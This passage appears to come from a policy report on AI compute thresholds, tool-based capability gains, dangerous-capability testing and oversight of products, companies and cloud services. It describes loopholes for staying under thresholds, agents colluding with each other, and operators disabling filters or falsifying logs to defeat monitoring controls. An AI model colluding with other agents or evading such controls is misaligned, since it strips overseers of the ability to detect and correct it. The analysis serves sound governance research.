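| Threshold (FLOP) | Gain allowed for, starting from 10^25 | Cost of a training run at the threshold | Known models above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | None (ten times higher) | $70 million | None in December 2024 |
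| 10^25 | 1 | $7 million | About 20 in December 2024 |
| 10^24 | 10 | $700,000 | 50 to 100 in mid-2025 |
| 5 × 10^23 | 20 | $350,000 | No separate count |
| 10^23 | 100 | $70,000 | Hundreds in December 2024 |

The mid-2025 figure comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The others come from *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025), which used Epoch AI's database. All of these figures are probably too low for December 2026, because the compute used for leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year up to 2024, and Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models would soon exceed 10^25.

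Counting developers makes a lower threshold look more manageable. Pistillo and Villalobos found fewer than 20 organisations with a model above 10^25 and fewer than 40 with one above 10^24. Lowering the threshold tenfold would have brought in perhaps 20 more organisations. A company that has built a testing process for one model can also reuse much of it for the next.

Erben and colleagues nevertheless recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26. They argue that 10^25 catches too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and that regulators can examine only a limited number of models properly. This fits their aim of finding the 10 to 20 leading models. A regulator with that aim doesn't need to allow for tools as long as they don't change how the models rank, but a regulator that wants to catch every model above a fixed level of capability does need to allow for them.

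But keeping the threshold at a fixed level of capability soon becomes impractical, even without counting tools. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a threshold of 10^25 set at the end of 2023 would have to fall to about 4 × 10^23 by the end of 2026. Allowing for a tenfold gain from tools would lower it to 4 × 10^22. Training with that much compute costs under $30,000 at the same prices, so the threshold would no longer exempt small developers.

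One compromise is to attach lighter duties to a lower threshold. A developer above 10^24 might only have to notify the regulator and run a short set of tests with tools, and the full duties would still begin at 10^25. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also suggests a lower threshold for open models, because others can train them further and the developer can't take them back. The same reasoning applies to tools, which others can also add after release.

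### Ways round a threshold

Pistillo and Villalobos support compute thresholds, but they list four techniques that could let a developer build a more capable model while staying below a threshold, and they propose a correction for each.

| Technique | Effect | Proposed correction |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model | Adds detectable general ability at about 15% of the original compute | Count it once it exceeds 15% |
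| Model reuse, in which a new model learns from an older one | Cuts training compute by up to about 10 times | Cover the new model if the older one exceeds the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold |
| Model expansion, which adds untrained parameters to a trained model | Saves 20 to 76% of training compute | Lower the threshold by a factor of two to five |
| Extra inference compute | Replaces about 100 times the training compute, for 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference | Convert the extra inference into training compute and add it |

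The most obvious loophole is model reuse. A developer could train a large model above the threshold, never release it, and use it to train a smaller model for sale. The proposed correction would cover the smaller model, but the EU guidelines exclude the compute used for the larger one.

The 15% figure for fine-tuning comes from a scaling law in which prediction error is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.15. Pistillo and Villalobos treat a 2% fall in error as the smallest reliable improvement, which takes 14.4% more compute (0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144). A 15% cut-off sensibly excludes trivial changes in general ability, but it would also exclude most training in tool use. Toolformer's training took about 0.1% of the original compute, or 1/150 of the cut-off.

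The correction for inference would catch some tool use indirectly. A model that runs hundreds of searches and reads the results uses a lot of inference compute, and some of that would count towards the threshold. But a single search that returns the one missing fact uses very little compute, however much it helps. Users also decide how long to run a model, so the developer can't know the total before release.

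Pistillo and Villalobos mention scaffolding as another way to add capability but propose no correction for it. The nearest precedent they describe is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered a copy of a regulated model "that has been combined with other software". Because the original model had to be regulated already, the bill would have covered large models built into new products but not small models with powerful tools.

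### A treaty with a separate limit on post-training

Proposals for international treaties usually set lower thresholds than existing laws. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists proposals ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. The most detailed recent draft is the one by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt progress towards superhuman AI. It has three thresholds:

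- Training runs above 10^24 FLOP are prohibited.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring.
- Further training of an existing model is prohibited above 10^23 FLOP.

The main limit is a ban, so it cannot be defended on the grounds that a threshold only selects models for study. Scher and colleagues justify the ban by saying that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and that too high a limit could be catastrophic.

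The separate post-training limit deals with existing models. Without it, a developer could take a model trained with 10^26 FLOP before the treaty and train it further with almost 10^24 FLOP. The limit would also stop the heaviest recent kinds of reasoning training. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total, and Erben and colleagues report that about 20% of that went on post-training. That is about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times the limit.

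Training a model to use tools would usually be allowed. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so teaching it to use tools at Toolformer's rate would take about 5 × 10^21 FLOP. That is a twentieth of the post-training limit and half the level at which monitoring begins.

None of the three thresholds covers connecting a tool to a model without further training. The draft treaty defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters, and its definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes those that do not change the parameters, "such as prompting". Monitoring the chips would not necessarily reveal the tools either. The treaty allows groups of up to 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities, and 16 of these chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. The 117 billion parameters of gpt-oss-120b take up 234 gigabytes at two bytes each,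 so anyone with 16 of the chips could run the model with any tools they liked.

The treaty therefore protects against the capability that tools add mainly by setting a low limit on new models. If tools were worth a factor of 20 in training compute on some task, a new model trained with 10^24 FLOP would perform that task like one trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP without tools. The limit doesn't protect against models that already exist. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if a trained model could cause a catastrophe just by being run, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would require "more invasive measures".

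## The case for testing models with full tool access

An alternative to counting training compute is to measure what a model can do with tools and base its developer's duties on the result. If a small model could break into a company's network using a command line and a search engine, its developer would have to take the same precautions as the developer of a large model with that ability.

In the policy section of their 2023 study, Davidson and colleagues recommended that developers test for dangerous abilities with the best tools, prompts and scaffolds available, and treat the result as a lower bound because somebody may later find better ones. They also proposed a safety buffer, under which precautions begin before a model reaches the capability level its developer considers dangerous.

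Models have some abilities only when they have tools. Davidson and colleagues cite one early agent that looked a person up on the internet and drafted a personalised phishing email, with several critical mistakes, and another that used robotic hardware to synthesise chemicals. Testing the underlying models without tools would have revealed neither ability.

But a test shows only that a model can do at least a certain amount, and that lower bound cannot show that the model is safe to release. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on the score that particular models will achieve. The buffer has to cover the difference between the two bounds, so it is an estimate of how much more people could get out of the model than the test did. If the buffer is too small, a dangerous model can pass even a careful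 test.

### Specifying a test

No test can include every tool, so the tester first has to decide whose tools to include. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, call the absolute ceiling of a model's capability "an increasingly elusive target". They say developers increasingly ask what an actor with given resources could get out of the model in a given time. Most of the team works at Google DeepMind, which has to run such tests itself.

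A malicious actor might be a lone novice, a criminal group or a government agency. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists three ways in which malicious actors differ: their skill at elicitation (getting a model to show the most it can do), their knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can afford. The institute uses its experiments to judge what each kind of actor could achieve.

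The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full, contains a good example of a precisely defined actor, although it concerns model theft. The actor is a group of about ten experienced security professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They have substantial equipment for cyberattacks but no existing access to the target.

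Next, the tester lists the tools and documents that the actor could have. For the group of ten, these would include a command line, a browser, a debugger and public databases of software flaws. For a novice trying to make a pathogen, they might be a search engine and a store of scientific papers. The tester cannot get some material, such as software flaws that a government has kept secret, and Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers work with national security authorities in those cases. Few actors hold such material, so a test modelled on ordinary criminals can leave it out.

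The tester also needs to know what the actor could do with the same tools but without the model. If a novice can already find instructions with a search engine, a model that finds them with the same search engine adds little danger. Human uplift studies measure what a model adds by comparing what people achieve with it to what they achieve with their normal resources.

Testing a model with full tool access requires building or borrowing a scaffold. In its guidelines on elicitation, METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, says the model must at least be able to reason step by step, use a command line and see the output, and keep track of long tasks. METR advises developers with several scaffolds to use whichever performs best. METR offers some basic scaffolds but expects AI companies to have much better ones, so an outside tester may underestimate a model unless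 the company shares its own.

The budget limits how long the model can keep trying. In a companion protocol, METR (2024) recommends spending at least twice as much on inference compute as the human labour for the task would cost. For a task that takes a specialist eight hours at $100 an hour, the model would get at least $1,600 of compute.

Before the real test, the tester tries the scaffold on practice tasks and looks at why the model fails. METR separates failures by how easily somebody else could fix them. If the scaffold accidentally cuts off the instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds, the tester should fix the fault or count the run as a success. If the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept, and the tester has already tried to correct this kind of mistake on the practice tasks, the run still counts as a failure.

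Tools often cause failures that are hard to classify. For example, a browser may display some websites badly, and fixing this may take separate code for each site. The tester can either repair such faults as they appear or deal with only the main ones and count the rest as failures. METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only" and had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

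METR's protocol turns the results into a single score. It groups tasks by how long they take a person. Level 0 covers tasks of 1 to 4 minutes, level 1 covers 4 to 16 minutes, and each further level is four times longer, up to 64 to 256 hours at level 6. The tester averages the success rates within each level and adds the averages together to get L. Then

horizon in hours = 4^L ÷ 60.

Suppose a model succeeds on all tasks at level 0, 94% at level 1, 80% at level 2, 50% at level 3, 10% at level 4 and none at higher levels. Then L is 3.34 and the horizon is 1.7 hours. Scores can vary a lot between identical runs, so a tester who wants to be 95% confident that a model is below some limit may have to run the whole set of tasks several times.

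### How wide the buffer should be

The tester can apply the buffer to the final score. Suppose that a horizon of 8 hours would be dangerous, and that the tester expects better tools and scaffolds to triple the model's horizon before the next test. Precautions should then begin at

8 ÷ 3 ≈ 2.7 hours.

The model with a horizon of 1.7 hours would pass, but one with a horizon of 3 hours would not, although its measured score is well under 8.

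Another method is to make the dangerous tasks easier to pass. Davidson and colleagues report that in 2023 Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and considered the threshold met if the model passed half the tasks. At a 10% success rate, someone who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts are independent.

Neither method shows how much improvement to expect. A tester might multiply the gains from separate enhancements. If a search engine and a scaffold were each equivalent to a fivefold increase in training compute, the two together would then count as a 25-fold increase. Davidson and colleagues suspect that this overstates the gain when the enhancements help with the same task. But an estimate based only on known tools could still be too low, because it omits gains from tools that nobody has built yet.

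The buffer can be narrower if the developer keeps control of the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how customers use it and switch off a feature that proves dangerous. The Code's Measure 5.1 lists monitoring and gradual release as examples of safety measures. The developer of an open model can't monitor downloaded copies or switch off their features, so the buffer has to cover every tool that users might attach during the model's useful life.

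### What the EU Code of Practice requires

Signing the Code is voluntary, but EU regulators presume that signatories who follow it comply with the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers this a strong incentive to sign. The Code applies to models rather than systems, but signatories should still consider other software that they can reasonably foresee people might combine with a model.

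Appendix 1.3 treats the ability to use tools and access to tools as separate sources of risk, so a model that is good at calling tools raises a concern even if its provider supplies none. Appendix 3.2 sets two minimum standards for tests. The provider must elicit the model's capabilities at least as well as relevant misusers could, and it must match the model's expected use, for example with "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access". Expected use includes the provider's planned products. It also includes products that the provider knows others have built on similar models, unless it can rule out a similar use of its own model.

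For models already in the upper tier, this largely settles whose tools a provider must consider. A provider cannot ignore a search engine just because customers must connect it themselves. The AI Act leaves the same question open when the Commission decides whether to designate a smaller model.

The Code is less exact about budgets and buffers. Testers must have enough compute for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. The buffer, which the Code calls a "safety margin", must allow for weak elicitation and for improvements after the test, but the provider chooses its size and must justify it.

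Adding a tool can require a new assessment. Signatories to the Code must update their report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, if a change materially undermines their case that the risks are acceptable. One of the Code's examples of such a change is "access to additional tools". A provider that deliberately makes the change must finish the new assessment before offering the changed model to customers. If somebody else connects the tool, the provider has a "reasonable amount of time" after finding out. A provider must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months unless, for example, nothing relevant has changed.

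Between full assessments, signatories run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, which can depend on training compute, inference compute or what the model can access. These lighter tests do not have to meet the standard in Appendix 3.2, so a provider could run them without tools and miss a change that a full test would find. METR (2025) has drafted an example framework with specific trigger points for both lighter and full tests.

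| | EU Code of Practice | METR's 2024 protocol and guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Those available to relevant misusers and those in expected products | The best available, including at least a command line |
| Budget | Adequate compute, with at least 20 business days for most tests | Inference compute worth at least twice the human labour |
| Buffer | Covers weak elicitation and later improvement, with no fixed size | Tester adjusts the score and declares that the buffer is sufficient |
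| New test | Before release, and before deliberate changes that undermine the safety case | Before decisions such as releasing a model or training a larger one |

To check testers' judgement, METR also proposes that they declare they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to find one. The Code requires independent external tests in most cases, and these could serve the same purpose if the outside team tries new tools instead of repeating the company's tests.

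There is still little official guidance on how to test models with tools. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide for outside testers from government bodies in nine countries and the EU. It gives instructions on elicitation but excludes tests of agents that use tools, because these raise further problems such as scaffold design. It refers readers to several other documents for those tests, including METR's protocol from March 2024.

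### What companies report

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published frameworks for assessing and reducing risks before release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* from May 2025 let the company release a model without stronger safeguards if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The policy did not quantify this buffer, unlike the company's 10% and 50% rules of 2023. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July and covers risk reports and their external review.

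How companies run their tests matters at least as much as how they word their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight companies reported about testing one model each.

| Company and model | Tools reported | Budget reported |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Tools and scaffolds in tests on biological and other weapons; a code editor and terminal in hacking tests | Five attempts at long virology tasks; flexible token limits in hacking tests |
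| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Tools in hacking tests | Twelve attempts in hacking tests |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Tools in hacking tests | 10 to 50 attempts in hacking tests |

All three companies reported using tools in hacking tests, but only Anthropic reported using them in tests about weapons. A hacking test makes little sense without a command line, while a biology test can consist of written questions. But a search engine could make a large difference in biology if it helps a model combine facts from many papers. Testing a model's biological knowledge without a search engine also doesn't test the product that most people use.

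The reports also show that setting a budget involves many choices. In tests of AI research, Google DeepMind used both 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours. Both add up to about 32 hours, but the short runs give the model more fresh starts, while the long ones give it more time to recover from mistakes. A rule that set only the total hours would let the company choose the number and length of runs.

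The Future of Life Institute found no mention of elicitation by Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. They may have done such work without publishing it. But the DeepSeek and Z.ai models in the comparison, R1 and GLM-4.6, are open, so anyone can attach tools to them without the developer's knowledge.

### Who has to test

The Code's standards normally apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Below that threshold, developers usually don't have to test a model, so what it can do with tools may go undetected, however good the available tests are.

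Giving every model the full examination would cost too much. METR designed its protocol for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a $3 million test would add 43% to the cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run and cost more than 40 times as much as a 10^23 FLOP run.

In a statement that the Future of Life Institute publishes with the Code, the chairs who drafted the chapter say they assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it. They warn that hundreds of models may pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years, and they urge the Commission to explore thresholds based on other factors, such as capability.

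A regulator can reach smaller models by waiting for evidence about a particular one, as the Commission can when it designates a model after an alert. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers watch agent leaderboards, code-sharing sites and social media for new ways to improve models, and a regulator could do the same. This takes few resources and covers tools that nobody foresaw. But the evidence usually appears after release, when a regulator can no longer recall an open model.

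Government testers can also use their own judgement to choose models. In its first year, the AI Security Institute focused on the systems it thought would give the best insight into the frontier of AI. This suits a research body with limited staff, but it tends to favour large, well-known models, and developers cannot tell in advance whether the institute will choose theirs.

A benchmark trigger would be more predictable. Any model that scored above a set level on a public benchmark, using a standard search engine and code interpreter, would have to undergo the full test. Regulators could check the scores of released models themselves. Under the Code, a signatory can already skip independent external testing if, among other conditions, its model scores no higher on lightweight benchmarks than a model that has been through the process. A regulator could use the same comparison to require the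 full test for any model that scores higher.

However, a trigger and a danger test require different tool setups. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out that a fair comparison may require the same prompts and settings for every model, while finding out what a model can do requires adapting them to that model. A standard toolset would suit comparison, but it would understate the capability of any model that works best with different tools. The toolset would also go out of date, as would the benchmark once most leading models scored near the top. And a developer would learn only after training whether it had to pay for a full test.

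Lighter duties at a lower compute threshold could consist of a cheap screening test with tools, for example from 10^23 FLOP, where the EU's lower tier begins. If 300 models qualified and each screening test cost $20,000, screening them all would cost $6 million. If 30 of them then needed a full test at $3 million each, the total would be $96 million, compared with $900 million for testing all 300 in full. The screening test alone would add 29% to the cost of the cheapest qualifying training runs, but only 3% at 10^24 FLOP.

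Such a test would miss some dangerous models because it allows fewer attempts. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task 10% of the time, it has a 73% chance of failing all of three attempts, but only a 0.5% chance of failing all of 50. A screening test would therefore need easier tasks whose results predict performance on the dangerous ones. In 2024, METR listed cheaper tests with a known relationship to the full ones as a goal for future work. The International Network still treats it as an open question whether tests that use less compute count as good practice.

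METR's protocol sets a provisional cut-off at a horizon of one hour. It treats a model below that as unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe by acting on its own, even if the developer scales it up fourfold. Leading models have since gone well beyond an hour, but the cut-off could still clear many small models that testers have equipped with good tools. It doesn't cover the risk from models that advise people on dangerous biology, so those would need a separate screening test.

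A screening test is the most promising of these options because it checks for the effect of tools before release, without relying on someone to raise an alarm. It still uses a compute threshold, but a much lower one, and crossing it costs the developer of a harmless model thousands of dollars instead of millions.

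## The case for regulating systems, companies and computing services too

Compute thresholds and capability tests both place duties on whoever trained the model. But other people keep adding tools, data and computing power after the developer has finished. A third group of researchers concludes that no measure of the model alone can account for these additions. They want regulators to supervise the products that companies build on models, the companies themselves and the cloud services that run the products. Most of them would keep compute thresholds in some form.

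### A threshold that moves

Hooker (2024), who then ran the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made an early case for this view in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Hooker objects that a FLOP count describes a single model, while harm comes from the whole system around it. Many commercial products pass each input through several models in turn. Each model may be weak and need little compute to train, and when Hooker wrote, no law specified whether to add up their training compute. Retrieval adds little or no training compute, but it can supply the up-to-date knowledge that some cyberattacks and biological weapons depend on. A user can also paste whole books into the input, so a model that learned little about a pathogen in training can still work from the relevant papers.

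Hooker also argues that a model's size has become a less reliable guide to its ability. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. This is weaker evidence about compute than it looks, because it groups models by parameter count, and small models often train on a great deal of text, which increases the compute they use.

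Hooker argues that fixed thresholds suit stable quantities such as birth weight, where doctors can use the same cut-off for many years. The relationship between compute and performance changes too fast for that. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, although the EU meant that threshold to identify the most advanced models.

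Hooker would instead rank each year's models on a risk index and examine the top 5 to 10%. The index would combine compute, a measure of general quality and tests for the dangers that governments fear most. Regulators could rank biological models separately from general-purpose ones. The EU already defines poverty in a similar way, as an income below 60% of the median, so the line rises with wages without a change in the law. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a short guide for policymakers, recommends a similar moving threshold and also suggests considering where a model is used and how many people it affects.

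If developers released 300 general-purpose models in a year, a regulator would examine 15 to 30 of them. These could include a small model with strong tools, if evaluators connected the tools before testing. The regulator would know its workload in advance, but developers could not tell whether their models qualified until they saw what competitors had released. Releasing another 300 trivial models would also double the number examined without increasing the danger.

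Hooker and the defenders of compute thresholds disagree partly about emphasis. Heim and Koessler call them "one tool among many" and want research on combining them with test results or user numbers. But they would start with compute and add other measures later, while Hooker sees no scientific basis for using an exact compute figure to sort models by risk.

### What better counting can fix

The 2025 essay by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind identifies three problems with the training-compute figure. Better counting could, in principle, fix two of them.

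Some computing operations add much more capability than others. Reasoning training raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, from 10% to 71%, and used a fifth as much compute as pre-training. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, and Epoch AI thinks the extra training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. The OpenAI comparison is less certain because o1 may not have been built on GPT-4o and also reasons for longer on each question.

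Other compute is never counted in a model's training total. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's ability and needed 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. The developer of Kimi K2 used models to generate whole practice environments, including tool descriptions, tasks and marking schemes. Epoch AI doubts that current rules count the compute used to generate such environments.

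A regulator could give compute used for reasoning training more weight and add the teacher model's compute to the student's. It would need to know how much each kind of compute contributes to capability. Researchers understand this poorly, but developers at least have records of how much compute they used.

Tools are the third problem for training-compute thresholds, because they can make a model more capable without using any more training compute. Epoch AI's main example is Claude Code, an Anthropic product that makes Claude a much better programming assistant by connecting it to external tools and databases. Claude's training compute would be the same if Anthropic had never built Claude Code. Epoch AI also illustrates the problem with a chart of o3 with and without tools.

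Epoch AI still expects the most advanced capabilities to appear in the models with the most training compute. It suggests combining compute thresholds with tests, and regulating particular applications or whole organisations.

### Adding inference to the score

Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, propose a measure that includes the compute spent on running a model:

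score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute).

They use logarithms because accuracy tends to rise by a similar amount each time either kind of compute is multiplied by ten. They call the formula "imperfect" and do not set values for the weights a and b.

The weights should reflect how easily one kind of compute can replace the other. Suppose that increasing inference compute 1,000-fold improves a model as much as increasing training compute 100-fold. In base-10 logarithms, these increases add 3 and 2, respectively. If a is the weight on training compute and b is the weight on inference compute, then 3b equals 2a, so b is two-thirds of a.

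With both weights set to 1, a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train and uses 10^16 FLOP on a task scores 24 + 16 = 40. A model with ten times the training compute and a tenth of the inference compute gets the same score. The formula could therefore cover a small model that works on a problem for a long time, including one that reads hundreds of search results.

A score that includes inference compute works badly for some tools. Suppose a model needs 500 tokens of written working to solve a problem, but only a 50-token program once it has a code interpreter. Its inference compute falls by about 90%, so its score falls, even if it now gets more answers right. Pasting in a long, irrelevant document raises the score. Users can also change the score by choosing how long a model runs. A regulator could use the highest setting a company offers on its own servers, but an open model has no such limit.

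### Gains that come from outside the model

Goemans and colleagues make the fullest case for regulating more than the model. They use "model-level governance" for measures that depend on a model's capabilities, such as testing it for dangerous abilities and adding safeguards. These measures work best when the developer can find the dangers before release. "Non-model gains" are improvements that don't come from pre-training or standard post-training, and they make the dangers harder to find. Goemans and colleagues divide these gains into three kinds.

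Inference gains come from letting a model compute for longer. Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini by repeatedly combining its own attempts. If extra computing lets open models match the ones that companies keep on their own servers, a user whom a company has blocked can switch to an open model.

Systems gains come from tools, scaffolds, elaborate prompts and fine-tuning for narrow purposes. Goemans and colleagues think most products add little, because standard tools are now so common that they don't change how dangerous a model is. But a few products extend what AI can do. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, an agent that gives a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw in software. Goemans and colleagues expect simple tools to help less as models improve,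 and complex systems to help more. Unlike a model hosted on its developer's own servers, a published scaffold can't be withdrawn.

Asset gains come from resources that the developer and its testers don't have, such as unpublished data on pathogens or specialised military hardware. Outsiders can hardly estimate these gains, but very few organisations have such resources, so asset gains are a weaker reason to change the rules for ordinary commercial models.

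Goemans and colleagues also expect gains from putting models in robots, from large numbers of AI systems interacting, and from models that keep learning after release. A model that keeps learning would change its own parameters, so the results of tests done before release would gradually stop applying to the model in use. An EU provider that ran this continued training would at least have to keep adding the compute it used to its total.

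### Supervising the builders of products

One of their proposals would give safety duties to companies whose products are much more capable than the models inside them. A company that turned another developer's model into a powerful hacking agent would have to test the agent and add safeguards, as many developers now do for their models. These duties would cover a dangerous product regardless of how much compute was used to train its model. The company that chose the tools also knows best how the product works.

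There are too many AI products for a regulator to examine them all. Builders use the same models for language-learning apps, legal assistants and customer service. Goemans and colleagues would leave most of these products to existing law, such as product liability and consumer protection, and concentrate on those that add a lot of capability, especially in programming, AI research and cybersecurity. Model developers could help by telling builders what they have and have not tested.

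But a regulator would first have to find those products. It could start with everything sold for finding software flaws, for example, but it would miss a general-purpose agent that was also good at finding them. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes a more gradual approach by Williams and colleagues, who would start with voluntary guidance for builders and duties for model developers, and regulate builders directly only later.

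The proposal would also move some responsibility away from model developers such as Google DeepMind, where most of Goemans's team works. That affiliation doesn't make the proposal wrong, and Google also sells finished products. But a company that builds on another developer's model often can't inspect or retrain it, so the company couldn't take over all of the developer's duties.

### Supervising companies

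In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) focus on regulating the companies that develop and deploy AI. Goemans and colleagues include this approach among their proposals. The rules could, for example, require a company to have a safety team and channels for staff to report concerns. Stricter rules could require it to register or obtain authorisation.

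If regulation applied to companies, a company's duties would continue when it improved a product without training a new model. Its internal rules could require a review before it released a new scaffold or let a model reason for longer. A training-compute threshold imposes no duties in either case if the model is below it.

California and New York already have a company-level test, revenue above $500 million, but it applies only to companies that have trained a model above the compute threshold. Without that condition, the laws could cover a high-revenue company that built agents on other companies' models. They would also cover banks and supermarkets that merely use AI, so lawmakers would need another criterion, such as spending on AI development. The laws would still not cover a start-up with an excellent scaffold and little revenue.

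Goemans and colleagues also acknowledge that licensing could protect established companies from competition, and that companies could treat the rules as paperwork. They add that company rules do little about open models, or about systems that many separate people build together. They propose using company rules as a base and adding more specific rules for products and cloud services. This seems reasonable for large AI companies, which often change their products and have the staff to review each change.

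### Supervising agents and cloud services

Rules for agents would limit what an AI system can access and do when it acts on its own. Goemans and colleagues suggest unique identifiers that show which agent did something, and standard ways for agents to communicate. They also want tests with several agents at once, because agents can collude or interfere with each other even if each behaves well alone. Neither a training-compute figure nor a test of one model would reveal these problems. But identifiers and access limits depend on the cooperation of whoever runs the agents, so a criminal could leave them out.

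Cloud companies could look for misuse by checking who their customers are, scanning content automatically, or monitoring for unusual patterns of computing. Somebody who runs hundreds of agents to search for software flaws may use far more inference compute than an ordinary customer. That extra compute could reveal a dangerous use of a small model, although Goemans and colleagues doubt that such use will always stand out.

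Privacy is the main objection. Checking individual queries can reveal what people ask about their health or work, whereas checking a training run reveals something about one company's project. Critics have also argued that identity checks for cloud customers conflict with privacy rules. Goemans and colleagues respond that a cloud company could inspect detailed logs only when several warning signs appear together, and could skip the inspection if a verified customer has a legitimate reason for the activity.

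Suppose a service has a million customers, ten of whom are planning attacks. A content scan that wrongly flags 1% of honest customers would flag about 10,000 people. If the company inspected only flagged accounts that also had a suspicious jump in computing use, and 1% of the honest ones did, it would inspect about 100 honest accounts. But if 80% of the attackers showed each sign, requiring both would detect only 64% of them, or about six of the ten. These figures assume the two signs are independent. In practice, honest security researchers would often trigger both, so the company would need a good way to verify them.

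### What companies could do now

Ansari rates twenty ways of controlling AI while it is in use. The ratings rely mainly on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud service. The technology needed for fifteen of the methods already exists in commercial products. Two could be ready within two to three years, two need five to ten years of research, and one is speculative.

Several of the fifteen deal directly with tools. A company can restrict which tools an agent may call, run its code in an isolated environment, record which documents it retrieved, and sign the record of its tool calls so that later changes can be detected. A regulator could use these records to learn what a model does with tools, which its training compute cannot show.

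However, Ansari's highest rating means only that the basic technology is in commercial use, not that a regulator could rely on it. A second rater checked seven of the twenty ratings and agreed exactly on five. The results are much less encouraging when Ansari considers who might try to defeat each method. The table shows how many of the twenty would be adequate.

| Who is trying to defeat the method | Low capability | Medium capability | State-level capability |
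|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody using a company's service | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| The organisation running the model | 9 | 2 | 0 |

Most of the methods depend on the honesty of the organisation that runs the model. A government that runs a model on its own computers can switch off the filters and falsify the logs. Someone who retrains a model can remove the safeguards in its parameters, but controls outside the model, such as account suspension, still work if it runs on a company's platform.

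Ansari expects the amount of compute to become a less reliable sign of dangerous use, because better algorithms let people do the same work with less. A limit on inference compute would therefore need regular updates, as a training threshold does.

### Open models on private computers

None of these proposals does much about a person who downloads an open model, connects tools and runs it privately, because that person sells no product, needs no cloud account and may not belong to a company. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues note that heavy inference can push people towards cloud services, but that smaller and more efficient models reduce this need.

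As a fallback, Ansari proposes controlling the chips. Goemans and colleagues suggest making society harder to attack. For example, US policy calls for federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screen orders for dangerous sequences. Screening can stop an order regardless of which model and tools helped design it, but many cyberattacks have no comparable physical step at which someone could stop them.

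An advantage of a training threshold is that it can require tests before a developer releases an open model, while the developer still has full control of it. Rules for cloud services cannot recover the model after its release.

### Whether the underlying model still matters most

Goemans and colleagues concede that many of the most impressive systems, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. If tools are dangerous mainly when combined with the best models, a compute threshold already covers those models, and regulators can require developers to test them with tools.

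One argument for regulating systems too is that ordinary models are also improving, so even if the best systems always use the best models, more people will be able to build a system dangerous enough to cause serious harm. This is a good argument if the regulator is worried about a fixed level of capability rather than about finding the leading models. The demonstrations don't establish how much smaller models can do, because a team that wants an impressive result will choose the best model it can get.

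Critics may also say that the proposals are premature and would demand too much of regulators' limited resources. Goemans and colleagues agree that some of the proposals may prove unworkable, but they want to prepare before model-level rules have clearly failed. For now, they call for better measurement of gains that come from outside the model, monitoring after release, and research into whether the other controls are feasible. A government could do all three without changing its compute threshold.

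## How much training compute the gains from tools are worth

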